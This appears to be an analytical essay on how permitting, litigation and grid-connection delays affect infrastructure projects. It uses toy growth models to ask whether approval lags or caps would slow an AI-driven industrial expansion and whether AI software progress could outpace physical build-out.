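The official duration of a review is counted only from the day the agency publishes its notice. Before that, a company may spend months on studies that the agency demands informally. Alex Herrgott, a former federal permitting official, calls this a "starting block loophole" (quoted in Soraghan 2026, *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*). The count then continues even if the developer pauses the project or changes the design. The Council also leaves out reviews that it knows agencies cancelled.

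Each year's median covers only the reviews that finished that year, so it would be badly misleading in a fast-growing economy. Suppose half of all reviews take one year and half take five. If agencies start the same number every year, half of the reviews finishing in any year will have taken five years. If the number started doubles every year, the one-year reviews finishing now began four years after the five-year ones, when agencies were starting 16 times as many reviews, so about 94% of finished reviews will have taken one year. The official median would be one year, even though half of new projects faced a five-year wait. The Council suggests grouping reviews by the year they began and accounting for unfinished ones, which would avoid this error.

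### Grid connections

A new power plant needs an agreement with the grid operator or utility before it can connect. The operator first studies what new equipment the grid would need and how much of the cost the developer should pay. Projects that have applied for these studies form the interconnection queue.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks American grid connection queues in an annual report. According to the American Public Power Association, the July 2026 edition counts 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage in the queues, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 at the end of 2023. In 2025, the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years, and from request to operation over five years. The previous edition, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), put the median from request to operation at 55 months for plants completed in 2024, compared with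 22 months in 2008.

The time to operation includes construction and equipment deliveries as well as approval. Among plants completed in 2024 with known dates, the median time from signing the agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 19 months in 2015. Solar farms built in California since 2018 typically took more than four years after signing. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to causes outside the connection process, such as finding a buyer for the electricity, getting other permits and waiting for transmission lines.

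The laboratory has usable dates for only 72% of completed projects. Texas, where connections are fast, supplied 55% of the 2024 sample, so the national median may understate the wait elsewhere.

The size of the backlog also overstates how much generating capacity slow studies are holding up. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity in connection requests made from 2000 to 2020 was operating, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Many requests were speculative, since a developer could cheaply enter several possible sites and keep the one with the lowest connection cost. These requests also slow down serious projects, because a late withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for other projects. Even among requests that reach a signed agreement, developers withdraw more than 40%.

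The queues offer some evidence on whether approvals rise with applications, and so on whether the approval process acts as a lag or a cap. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, paused its review of new requests in 2022 and did not plan to resume until 2026. MISO, which covers much of the central United States, won federal permission in January 2025 to limit the size of its queue. But later that year, four regions signed record volumes of agreements, with more than 30 gigawatts each in California and Texas. Grid operators can evidently expand their capacity to approve projects, but they took years to do so, even though requests were growing far more slowly than doubling every year.

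Rules make a large difference to how long grid connections take. Since 2010, projects in Texas have taken an average of 23 months to get a connection agreement, compared with 35 months for the most similar type of request elsewhere. Texas requires fewer grid upgrades before a plant connects, and instead orders plants to cut output when the lines are full. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee puts Texas's advantage at about two years.

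High prices have not eliminated these waits. *Queue Update*, published by the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, reports that PJM's auctions for future generating capacity reached their maximum price three years in a row. Yet the latest auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new generation and upgrades to existing plants, because connection times, upgrade costs and waits for equipment limited how much could be built in time.

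### Lawsuits over environmental reviews

Opponents of a project can sue the agency that approved it, often arguing that the agency's environmental review was inadequate. Carlton Fields' *NEPA*, a law firm's note, estimates that they file 100 to 150 cases a year under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, calculated that only one NEPA decision in 450 went to court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* objects that this average is a poor guide to large projects because it includes huge numbers of minor decisions.

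The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* found that impact statements account for 1% of reviews but 37% of district court rulings. Combining those shares with Ruple and Race's rate suggests that roughly one impact statement in 12 ends up in court. The rate is far higher for some energy projects. Among those that had completed an impact statement, Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found court challenges to 12 of 32 solar projects and 8 of 16 wind projects.

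The median project in the Breakthrough Institute's dataset of over 1,400 cases spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. Liscow gives a median of 18 months. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) warns that the institute's durations may be too long, because its data miss many cases that end without a published ruling, such as settlements, which may come sooner.

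Appeals take longer. The widely quoted average of 4.2 years, from the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, runs from the publication of an environmental review to the appeals court's ruling, so it includes the time before anyone sued. But McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting* presents it as the time such cases take to resolve.

Agencies usually win NEPA lawsuits. They won about 80% of appeals from 2013 to 2022, and only 26% of the rulings in the institute's larger dataset found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that agencies won 22 of 32 appeals outright in 2025 and lost three outright.

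A lawsuit doesn't necessarily stop work. The Breakthrough Institute describes the Smokey Project, a plan to thin a California forest to reduce fire risk. The project was in court from September 2013 to June 2019, but a court order blocked it only from February 2017 to March 2018. The main work still had not begun when a wildfire burned the whole site in 2020. The Forest Service may have been reluctant to start work that a judge could halt.

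The threat of a lawsuit also makes reviews longer. According to The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), Bennon and Wilson found that judges defer much less to agencies on topics their reviews left out, so agencies try to study everything. This seems to work, since Ruple and Race found that opponents were less likely to challenge impact statements that took longer to prepare. Bagley thinks defensive measures by agencies and developers account for most of the cost of federal permitting. A law that shortened reviews without changing the risk in court might therefore move some of the delay from agencies to the courts.

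### Power lines, mines and nuclear plants

High-voltage lines are especially slow to approve because they cross many properties and jurisdictions. Liscow writes in *The Law and Economics of Permitting* that American lines take about a decade, if they get built at all. No Labels' *From Gridlock to Action*, citing an industry group, gives an average of 6.5 years for the review alone. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles between New Mexico and Arizona, applied to use federal land in 2008 and started construction in September 2023.

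Permitting is no faster in Europe, where the European Commission's 2023 grid plan put it at eight to ten years for high-voltage projects. In Britain, the average time to win consent for a major infrastructure project rose from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years in 2021, according to the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the government. China approved a 3,300-kilometre transmission line from Xinjiang to Anhui at the end of 2015 and had it running in 2019. Lines can evidently be built much faster than Western approvals allow, at least where the state can settle objections quickly.

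Time estimates for mines differ more than tenfold because they measure different things. The US Government Accountability Office found that federal reviews of mining plans approved from 2010 to 2014 took about two years on average, with individual reviews ranging from about a month to over 11 years. McKinsey estimates eight to nine years for permitting, but it weights projects by investment, so the largest mines count most. S&P Global's 2024 study of mine development found that going from discovery to production takes nearly 29 years in the United States, including years when the owner was still exploring or waiting for a better metal price.

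Nuclear plants can spend longer in construction than in licensing. Southern Company applied in March 2008 for a licence to build and run two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia, and received it in February 2012. The first reactor entered commercial operation in July 2023. Design changes, faulty work and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the main contractor, caused much of the delay after licensing. Inspectors also had to confirm during construction that the plant matched its licence, so the 11 years of building include some approval time.

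Licensing has become faster for at least one newer design. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about a year and a half after accepting the application.

### Chip factories and data centres

The regional averages of 1.6 to 2.2 years that GATE takes from VerWey are measured from the start of construction, so they leave out any wait before it. Micron announced its chip complex near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022, but construction didn't begin until January 2026, more than three years later. Local officials finished the environmental review in November 2025. Micron was also negotiating subsidies during those years, so not all of the wait was approval time.

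Some approvals come during construction. C. C. Wei, the chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, said in 2025 that Arizona had lacked rules for many parts of the company's factory there, so TSMC paid $35 million to help establish 18,000 rules. The factory took about three and a half years from the start of construction to mass production, compared with about two years and eight months for TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, Japan.

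Data centres are quicker to build, taking about 12 to 18 months according to Virginia's legislative auditors. Zoning delays are harder to measure because thousands of counties and towns make the decisions separately. Until March 2025, Loudoun County in Virginia allowed data centres in many areas without a vote by elected officials, so a developer needed little more than a site plan and building permits. In neighbouring Prince William County, landowners sought approval for a large data centre district in 2021. The county rezoned the land in December 2023, but a judge voided the rezoning in August 2025.

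Developers can sometimes avoid these steps by reusing a building. In 2024, xAI took about four months to install 100,000 AI chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis. It powered them partly with gas turbines that it treated as temporary, and the county did not issue an air permit for turbines at the site until July 2025.

Getting an electricity connection may take longer than zoning and construction combined. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centres could wait up to seven years for one. Texas connects power plants quickly, but in August 2026 its governor ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection and halted approvals until the audits were complete, according to Interconnection.fyi.

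### How stages overlap: the Thacker Pass mine

Lithium Americas is building a lithium mine on federal land at Thacker Pass in Nevada. The mine's main stages show why adding up separate durations can be misleading.

| Stage | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| Lawsuits against the approval | February 2021 | July 2023 |
| Federal loan, from application to closing | April 2022 | October 2024 |
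| Early site work | March 2023 | Continued into main construction |
| Main construction | April 2025 | Late 2027 (planned) |

The review took 12 months, the lawsuits 29 and the loan 30, for a total of 71. But because the lawsuits and the loan process overlapped, only 57 months passed from the start of the review to the closing of the loan. State permitting overlapped with the first year of litigation, and the company began early site work before the appeals court ruled.

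The federal review was unusually fast and the courts never halted the project, but the company did not commit to full construction until more than four years after the approval. Lithium prices fell sharply in 2023, and the company still needed its loan and an investment from General Motors. An even faster review would probably have made little difference to the opening date.

### How much of the delay approvals cause

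Bagley's review of the evidence concludes that federal permitting substantially hinders construction, but that existing studies can't reliably estimate how much. Projects differ in too many ways, and researchers can't observe projects that developers abandoned before applying. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 congressional report that found little data showing that it is, but a lack of data doesn't show that the delays are small.

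Resources for the Future found that, among projects with an impact statement, 11 of 24 solar projects and 6 of 14 wind projects took more than four years after the review to be built and start operating. Developers' financial problems sometimes contributed, and grid connections probably did too. Court challenges helped end three projects and significantly delayed six others. Yet among projects that survived, those challenged in court took about as long after the review, on average, as those that weren't. The sample is too small to rule out a delay of several months, and the comparison excludes cancelled projects, the worst outcomes.

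Arranging finance for a project can take years after it is approved. In Britain, the energy company EDF received planning consent for two reactors at Hinkley Point in March 2013 but committed to building them only in September 2016, after negotiations over their funding and the price of their electricity.

Removing an approval saves less time when other delays overlap with it. For example, a power plant might face a three-year review and a 30-month wait for a transformer. Abolishing the review would save only six months if the developer orders the transformer when the review starts, but the full three years if the developer waits for approval before ordering.

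Delays measured today are an uncertain guide to an economy run by robots. Such an economy would presumably have plenty of builders and, eventually, electrical transformers, and financing might be easier to raise. Approvals that cause little delay now, because something else takes longer anyway, could then become the main constraint. Even if a study correctly finds that permits now add only a few months to a project, that figure would be unreliable in a growth model of a fully automated economy.

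### How far recent reforms have moved the numbers

Congress set a two-year deadline for most impact statements in 2023, but their median duration had already fallen from 3.6 to 2.5 years between 2019 and 2021, so the deadline can't explain most of the improvement up to 2024. According to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026), the government later withdrew its central NEPA regulations and, since July 2025, has let developers pay 125% of a review's cost in return for a one-year deadline. This is one case where a developer can buy faster approval, as in GATE, although opponents may still sue afterwards.

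The White House told Soraghan that the Interior Department now completes impact statements in at most 28 days, which would be almost 30 times as fast as the 2024 median. Developers have told Herrgott that draft statements arrive 30% to 50% sooner. But officials have published too little data to establish whether permitting has become faster overall. Firmer figures exist for one step in approving gas pipelines. The time between the completed review and the final order fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 days in 2025, although the difference from earlier administrations is smaller.

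Agencies have saved some of this time by skipping public comment, which could make their decisions easier to challenge in court. The same administration has blocked wind projects, so approvals have become faster for some industries and slower for others. Bagley expects time limits alone to achieve little, because agencies would still fear losing in court. In early December 2026, Congress was considering a broader permitting bill. Transmission lines would gain the most from it, according to St. John (2026), *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*.

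Reforms to grid connections have had clearer effects. A federal order in 2023 required grid operators to study projects in groups and demand larger deposits, which discourages speculative requests. S&P Global (2026) reports that California's queue has since halved, from 363 to 182 gigawatts, while the Texas queue has grown. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that plants completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those completed in 2025. Projects that withdrew did so after a median of 21 months, down from 35.

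Part of the change is administrative. In May 2026, PJM removed 353 old requests that had not moved to its new process. If a project that reapplied is recorded as a new request, its measured wait will be shorter than its actual wait.

The table gives typical durations by type of project. Because stages overlap, adding the columns would often overstate the total.

| Project | Approval time | Building time | What the figures cover |
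|---|---|---|---|
| US project needing an impact statement | 2.2 years median; 3.8 years mean | Varies | Notice to final statement in 2024; notice to decision in 2021–2024 |
| US power plant | Over 3 years | Up to about 3 years | Request to connection agreement; agreement to operation, including equipment and other permits |
| High-voltage line | 6.5 years in the US; 8 to 10 in the EU | About 3 years for China's Xinjiang–Anhui line | Average US review; EU permitting |
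| US mine | 2 years; 8 to 9 if weighted by investment | About 2.5 years planned at Thacker Pass | Federal plan review; all permitting |
| US nuclear plant | 4 years | 11 years | Vogtle's first new reactor, from application to licence and from licence to operation |
| Chip factory | Over 3 years for Micron in New York | 1.6 to 2.2 years | Announcement to construction, including subsidy talks; regional averages |
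| US data centre | Months to several years for zoning; up to 7 years for power in northern Virginia | 12 to 18 months | Local examples, a utility's warning and typical construction |
| Lawsuit over a US environmental review | 19 months median | Can overlap | Time in court, whether or not work stopped |

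## What adding approval time does to the estimates: a worked calculation

Approvals for large projects take from a few weeks to more than a decade. How much these waits would slow an automated economy depends on how much capital sits idle during them and whether authorities can approve more projects when firms apply for more. Both effects are easy to calculate in Binder's toy model of a single-industry economy. Binder published the model to explain construction lags, so applying it to approvals is an illustration, not one of Binder's estimates.

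### If capital waits in every round of growth

Suppose each unit of capital yields a units of output a year, and the owners reinvest all of it. New capital starts work T years after the economy commits output to it. The capital starting work today therefore comes from the output of T years ago:

dK/dt = a K(t − T)

The left side is the capital added per year. On the right, K(t − T) is the capital stock T years ago, and multiplying it by a gives output at that time.

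If the economy grows steadily at a rate g, the left side equals gK(t), and the stock T years ago was today's stock multiplied by e^(−gT). Dividing both sides by K(t) leaves

g = a e^(−gT)

The equation is easiest to solve by trial because g appears on both sides. (The exact solution is W(aT)/T, where W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of xe^x.) The natural choice for a is 0.79, the maximum growth rate that *The AI industrial explosion* gives for an economy that has no lags and runs its plants day and night. With a two-year lag, g is 0.37. At that rate, the economy was 47% of its present size two years ago, and 47% of 0.79 is 0.37.

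| Lag (years) | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time if waits vary widely | Doubling time if owners reinvest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

With a ten-year lag, the economy still doubles every 4.3 years. That is growth of about 17% a year, far above today's rate, and the lag would have to reach roughly 110 years to bring growth down to 3%. Each added year also lowers growth by less than the one before. Cutting the lag from ten years to nine raises the growth rate by only 0.01, while cutting it from one year to zero raises it by 0.30. A reform that takes a year off a very slow process would therefore do little for growth by itself.

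However, growth can exceed today's rate without being explosive. With full reinvestment, a lag of more than 4.2 years brings growth below 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. If people consume half of what the economy could reinvest, a lag of about 19 months is enough. Both lags are within the range of approval times that large projects face now.

The fourth column uses the moving average from Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, which has the same effect as letting approval times vary, with many short waits and a few very long ones. Growth is faster than with a fixed lag because projects approved quickly start compounding early. Real approval times vary a lot, so using their average as a fixed lag would overstate the slowdown.

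The lag in the formula covers construction as well as approval. With half a year for construction and no approval time, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.59, close to the 0.58 from Binder's full model when all capital takes half a year to build. Adding two years of approval would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.0.

Economists studied this kind of equation well before the debate about AI. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a mathematical survey, describes models in which production depends on the capital stock a fixed "gestation period" earlier. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that such an economy has only one steady growth path and approaches it with oscillations. They arise because current capital depends on past investment. If authorities stopped accepting applications for a year, for example, few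 plants would open T years later, which would leave less output to reinvest in the next round.

### If firms can apply in advance

The formula assumes that the factory is already built and sits idle until it is approved. Most approvals come earlier, because a developer usually applies with drawings and studies and buys the steel and machinery after getting permission. If firms can apply years ahead, approval time delays the start of the boom but hardly affects the growth rate afterwards.

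An economy that did not grow for five years and then grew at 0.79 would, after 20 years, be more than 1,000 times as large as one that had grown at 0.24 throughout. If investors saw the boom coming and applied for approval before it began, even the initial delay could disappear.

Los Angeles already has a market for land sold with approved building plans. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, found that developers pay 50% more for such land, which makes up a quarter of land sales in some neighbourhoods. Many of the sellers are specialised investors who buy a site, get a project approved and sell the two together. Developers who buy approved land are about 10 percentage points more likely to finish within four years, compared with a base rate of 35%. But Soltas and Gruber also found that preapproval shifts the wait almost one-for-one from the developer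 to the landowner, who has to start early and pay for the time.

Small early payments can add up when growth is fast. Suppose a share p of a plant's cost falls T years before it opens, and the rest when it opens. The growth rate is then

g = a / (1 − p + p e^(gT))

If p is 1, this is the earlier formula. With a five-year wait, spending 1% of the cost in advance lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.64, and spending 5% lowers it to 0.50. A rate of 0.50 still means a doubling every 1.4 years, but the drop shows that "paperwork is cheap" is only approximately true. Only spending that uses up real resources counts here, such as drilling test wells or preparing a site. AI would make design and legal work much cheaper. Buying land early doesn't count, because it uses up no steel or machinery and the seller can reinvest the money, although a small firm may find it hard to finance.

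Some rules are designed to make early applications expensive. According to Rand and colleagues, the 2023 federal reform requires larger deposits from power plant developers, who must also control 90% of the site before they can request a grid connection. That makes it harder to apply five years ahead.

Early applicants would also have to know what they wanted to build. An approval often covers a specific design, and a robot factory designed five years before it opened could be obsolete by then. This problem doesn't arise in Binder's estimate, which holds technology constant, but it would in any economy where robots were improving quickly.

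*Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) found that American commercial building projects spent an average of 17 months in planning, or more than 28 months when weighted by cost. Regulation helped explain the differences in planning time, though planning also includes design and finance. With a 28-month delay, the economy would double every two years if all capital sat idle during the wait, or in about eleven months if only the plans were delayed and they cost almost nothing.

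### If authorities can approve only so many projects

If firms apply for approval in advance, the burden shifts from them to the authorities. In an economy that doubles every year, firms will open plants at 32 times today's rate five years from now. If approval takes five years, they must already be filing applications at that higher rate. The authorities would have about 45 years' worth of construction under review, at the current rate of building. The number of cases would double every year, so the authorities' capacity would have to grow about 1,000-fold in ten years.

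If the number of approvals per year can't grow with the economy, growth becomes linear. Suppose an economy starts with 100 factories, each of which can build another in a year, and the authorities approve no more than 200 new factories annually. The total doubles to 200 in the first year and to 400 in the second, then rises by only 200 a year.

| Year | Factories without a cap | Factories with a cap | Growth over the following year with a cap |
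|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 3 | 800 | 600 | 33% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 20 | About 105 million | 4,000 | 5% |

The cap makes no difference for the first two years, so an observer in year two would conclude that approvals were no obstacle. Growth falls below the explosive threshold two years later, and below 3% in the 34th year. If factories also wear out after 20 years and their replacements need approval, the number of factories never exceeds 4,000.

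Because the cap limits how many factories may open, building better ones wouldn't help. Building larger ones would, unless the authorities counted floor area or megawatts instead. Applying earlier wouldn't help either, because it only lengthens the queue. If firms in the example applied to build everything they could, a firm applying at the end of year five would wait six years, and one applying at the end of year ten would wait 36 years. An approval time measured before the boom would be useless in the formula, because the wait under a cap depends on how many others have applied.

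### Which result fits which institution

The formula's harsh version applies to approvals that come after most of the money has been spent, when even a short wait is costly. This happens when a finished power station is waiting for its grid connection, a factory can't open without an operating licence, or a court stops a half-built project.

Building permits and many environmental reviews are closer to the case of applying in advance, if the office accepts early applications and has the staff to process them. A zoning rule that allows factories throughout a district is better still, because one decision covers many buildings.

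Firms can't always apply early, however. The grid operator PJM was closed to new connection requests for several years, so a developer in its region couldn't start the process even with a site, a design and money. According to S&P Global, requests still active in PJM's queue fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 gigawatts in June 2026.

Texas is moving towards something close to an approval cap for data centres and other large electricity users. Its grid operator, ERCOT, used to have utilities study each request separately. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes a new process, starting with a group called Batch Zero, in which requests are studied together and share the available transmission capacity, however many there are. The process is also meant to plan new lines where feasible, so the cap can rise, but those lines will need their own approvals.

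Software could relieve a shortage of reviewers, and the American Public Power Association reports that many grid operators are adopting automation and AI to speed up connection studies. But software wouldn't free up capacity on a full transmission line. An authority might therefore impose a lag in one part of its work and a cap in another, and the cap would determine how fast the economy could grow in the long run.

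### Do approvals rise when applications surge?

If review adds a fixed lag, approvals per year rise as much as applications did, one review period later, and the wait stays the same. A cap on approvals per year keeps them flat, so the wait grows as applications increase.

Annual requests to connect power plants to the American grid rose steeply from 2013 to 2023. The median time from request to operation was about 50% longer for plants completed in 2024 than for those completed in 2015. A fixed approval delay would not have lengthened as requests rose, although construction and equipment queues account for some of the increase.

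But approvals rose too, at least in Texas. Rand and colleagues have signing dates for 93% of the connection agreements there, and their sample includes 56 agreements for 2018 and 135 for 2023, an increase of about 19% a year. California's less complete figures were 22 and 25 for the same years, before its record year in 2025. If approvals across a whole economy rose by 19% a year and nothing else limited growth, output would double about every four years, which is much faster than today but well short of doubling every year.

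Natural gas plants look worse. Wood Mackenzie's *5 key questions about US grid interconnection answered* reports that new applications had broken annual records by mid-2025, while successful agreements had fallen 25% since 2022. The comparison isn't conclusive, because many recent applicants would still have been under review even if grid operators had had ample staff.

The surge in requests from large electricity users in Texas is closer to what an industrial explosion would bring. Requests rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 89% of it from data centres. That is a sevenfold rise in about a year and a half, faster than the annual doubling in the example. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*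 reports that the review system, built for 40 to 50 projects, had bogged down under 225 new requests.

In March 2026, when requests stood at about 410 gigawatts, ERCOT had approved only about 9 gigawatts to draw power, and about 4 were operating, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. The other 400 can't be assumed to have been held up by officials. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that more than 300 gigawatts of that later total had no studies submitted, and that ERCOT often knew very little about the projects. When filing is cheap, requests from firms reserving a place years ahead look the same as requests from speculators.

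A fair test would count only applicants who had a site and money, and compare approvals with applications from one review period earlier. PJM's reopened queue may soon make this test possible. Its first new cycle has 715 projects with more than 200 gigawatts of capacity, all of which had to qualify for study. If PJM later reviews a much larger group in the same time, its review process adds only a lag, and growth could stay exponential. If review time instead rises in proportion to the size of the group, there is a cap on how much PJM can review each year.

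## Why software progress meets fewer approvals than construction

A new data centre in Texas has to wait for the grid operator's approval before it can draw power, but a data centre that is already running needs no further approval to run better software. This difference is the basis of an argument about the order of events in an AI takeoff:

1. AI systems can become much more capable on computing hardware that companies have already installed.
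2. Improving them this way needs no new site, building permit or agreement from neighbours.
3. Expanding physical production needs many separate approvals.
4. Those approvals take longer than AI software takes to double in efficiency.

If all four claims are true, software takes off first and the physical economy follows, delayed by the wait for approvals as well as by construction time.

Scott Alexander comes close to this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He writes that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI progress, and regulations and the time it takes to build factories to slow automation. AI would then get slightly smarter, automate slightly more of the economy, and repeat the cycle over decades. *AI 2027* rejects the bottleneck on AI progress, because smarter researchers can use the same chips more efficiently. In its scenario, this leads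 in about a year to "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Alexander doesn't estimate how much delay regulation and factory construction would each add.

Forethought also expects software to advance first, but for purely technical reasons. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and robot technology every one to four years. Robots also take longer to copy than software does. These differences would exist even without planning law, though politics affects how long software stays ahead.

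The claims about construction are easy to support. A typical American power plant now takes about five years from its grid connection request to operation, and software that doubled in efficiency every year would improve 32-fold in that time. Needing several approvals lengthens the wait, because a plant has to wait for the slowest. If it needs ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving within a year, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. The claims about software are more doubtful, because companies may need more chips to keep improving it, and governments have begun to consider approvals for AI models.

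### Progress on hardware that companies already have

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* gives a figure ten times as high, but a commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the difference. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

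Anthropic published unusually direct evidence in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he still called computing power an important foundation.

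The word "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations.

The disclosure also covers only the training of finished models, leaving out the computing used for experiments, failed runs and the AI workers that help the company's researchers. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's total spending on computing was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic has therefore shown that better models don't always need bigger training runs, but not how fast models would improve if the company stopped adding chips.

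Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback, raises a similar problem because it also uses computing power. Three successive Claude Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, though they had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning presumably explains much of the gain.

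Some algorithmic improvements also work much better on large amounts of hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At about 10^15 training operations, switching to the transformer helped as much as using roughly 6 times more compute. At 10^17, it helped as much as using 28 times more. The researchers extrapolate that the figure was 91 times at the scale used when the transformer was introduced in 2017. Efficiency gains measured while training runs were growing may therefore overstate how much the same ideas would have helped on a fixed set of chips.

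### Whether research stalls without more chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks on AI that improves itself: human labour, computing power (compute) for experiments, compute for inference (running the AI systems that do the research), and compute for training. Building permits affect all three kinds of compute, because increasing compute eventually requires more data centres and power.

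METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

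In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If software used to provide half of the progress and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally to software research, so a threefold speed-up from labour alone requires nine times as much effective labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra puts the increase at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

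But Anthropic probably increased its compute for experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

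S ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

S is the speed of software progress, L is research labour (human or artificial), and C is research compute. If AI multiplies labour by ten and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and compute substitute well for each other, so software progress could accelerate without many more chips. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, labour can hardly replace compute at all.

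The table gives the initial speed of software progress, compared with today, under Greenblatt's formula and at the two extremes. The "full substitutes" column uses the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

| Change in inputs | Full substitutes | Greenblatt's formula | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, same compute | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 55 | 12.6 | 1 |
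| 10 times the labour, 4 times the compute | 7.3 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 100 times the labour, 4 times the compute | 57 | 23.5 | 4 |

If substitution is impossible, a planning board that blocks a data centre also slows software progress. The effect could be large even under Greenblatt's formula. Suppose a company's research compute would have grown fourfold a year, but grid delays hold it flat for two years. At the end of that period, the company has a sixteenth of the compute it expected, and its software progresses at about 29% of the speed it would have reached.

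*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from late 2025, assumes that progress in algorithms follows growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, it estimates that AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, with 80% reliability, seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. Anthropic's spending has kept growing since then, so its progress in 2026 doesn't test what happens when compute growth slows.

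Alexander accepts part of the objection but thinks small gains would add up. For example, he thinks making the same researchers faster should help even if they have no more chips. The *AI 2027* team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and unchanged compute, and most said somewhat faster. Their answers are weak evidence for an explosion because they were guessing about working conditions they had never experienced. In November 2025, Epoch AI called for experiments to settle the debate. Its page on *AI software progress* describes the existing data and assumptions as shakier than most people realise.

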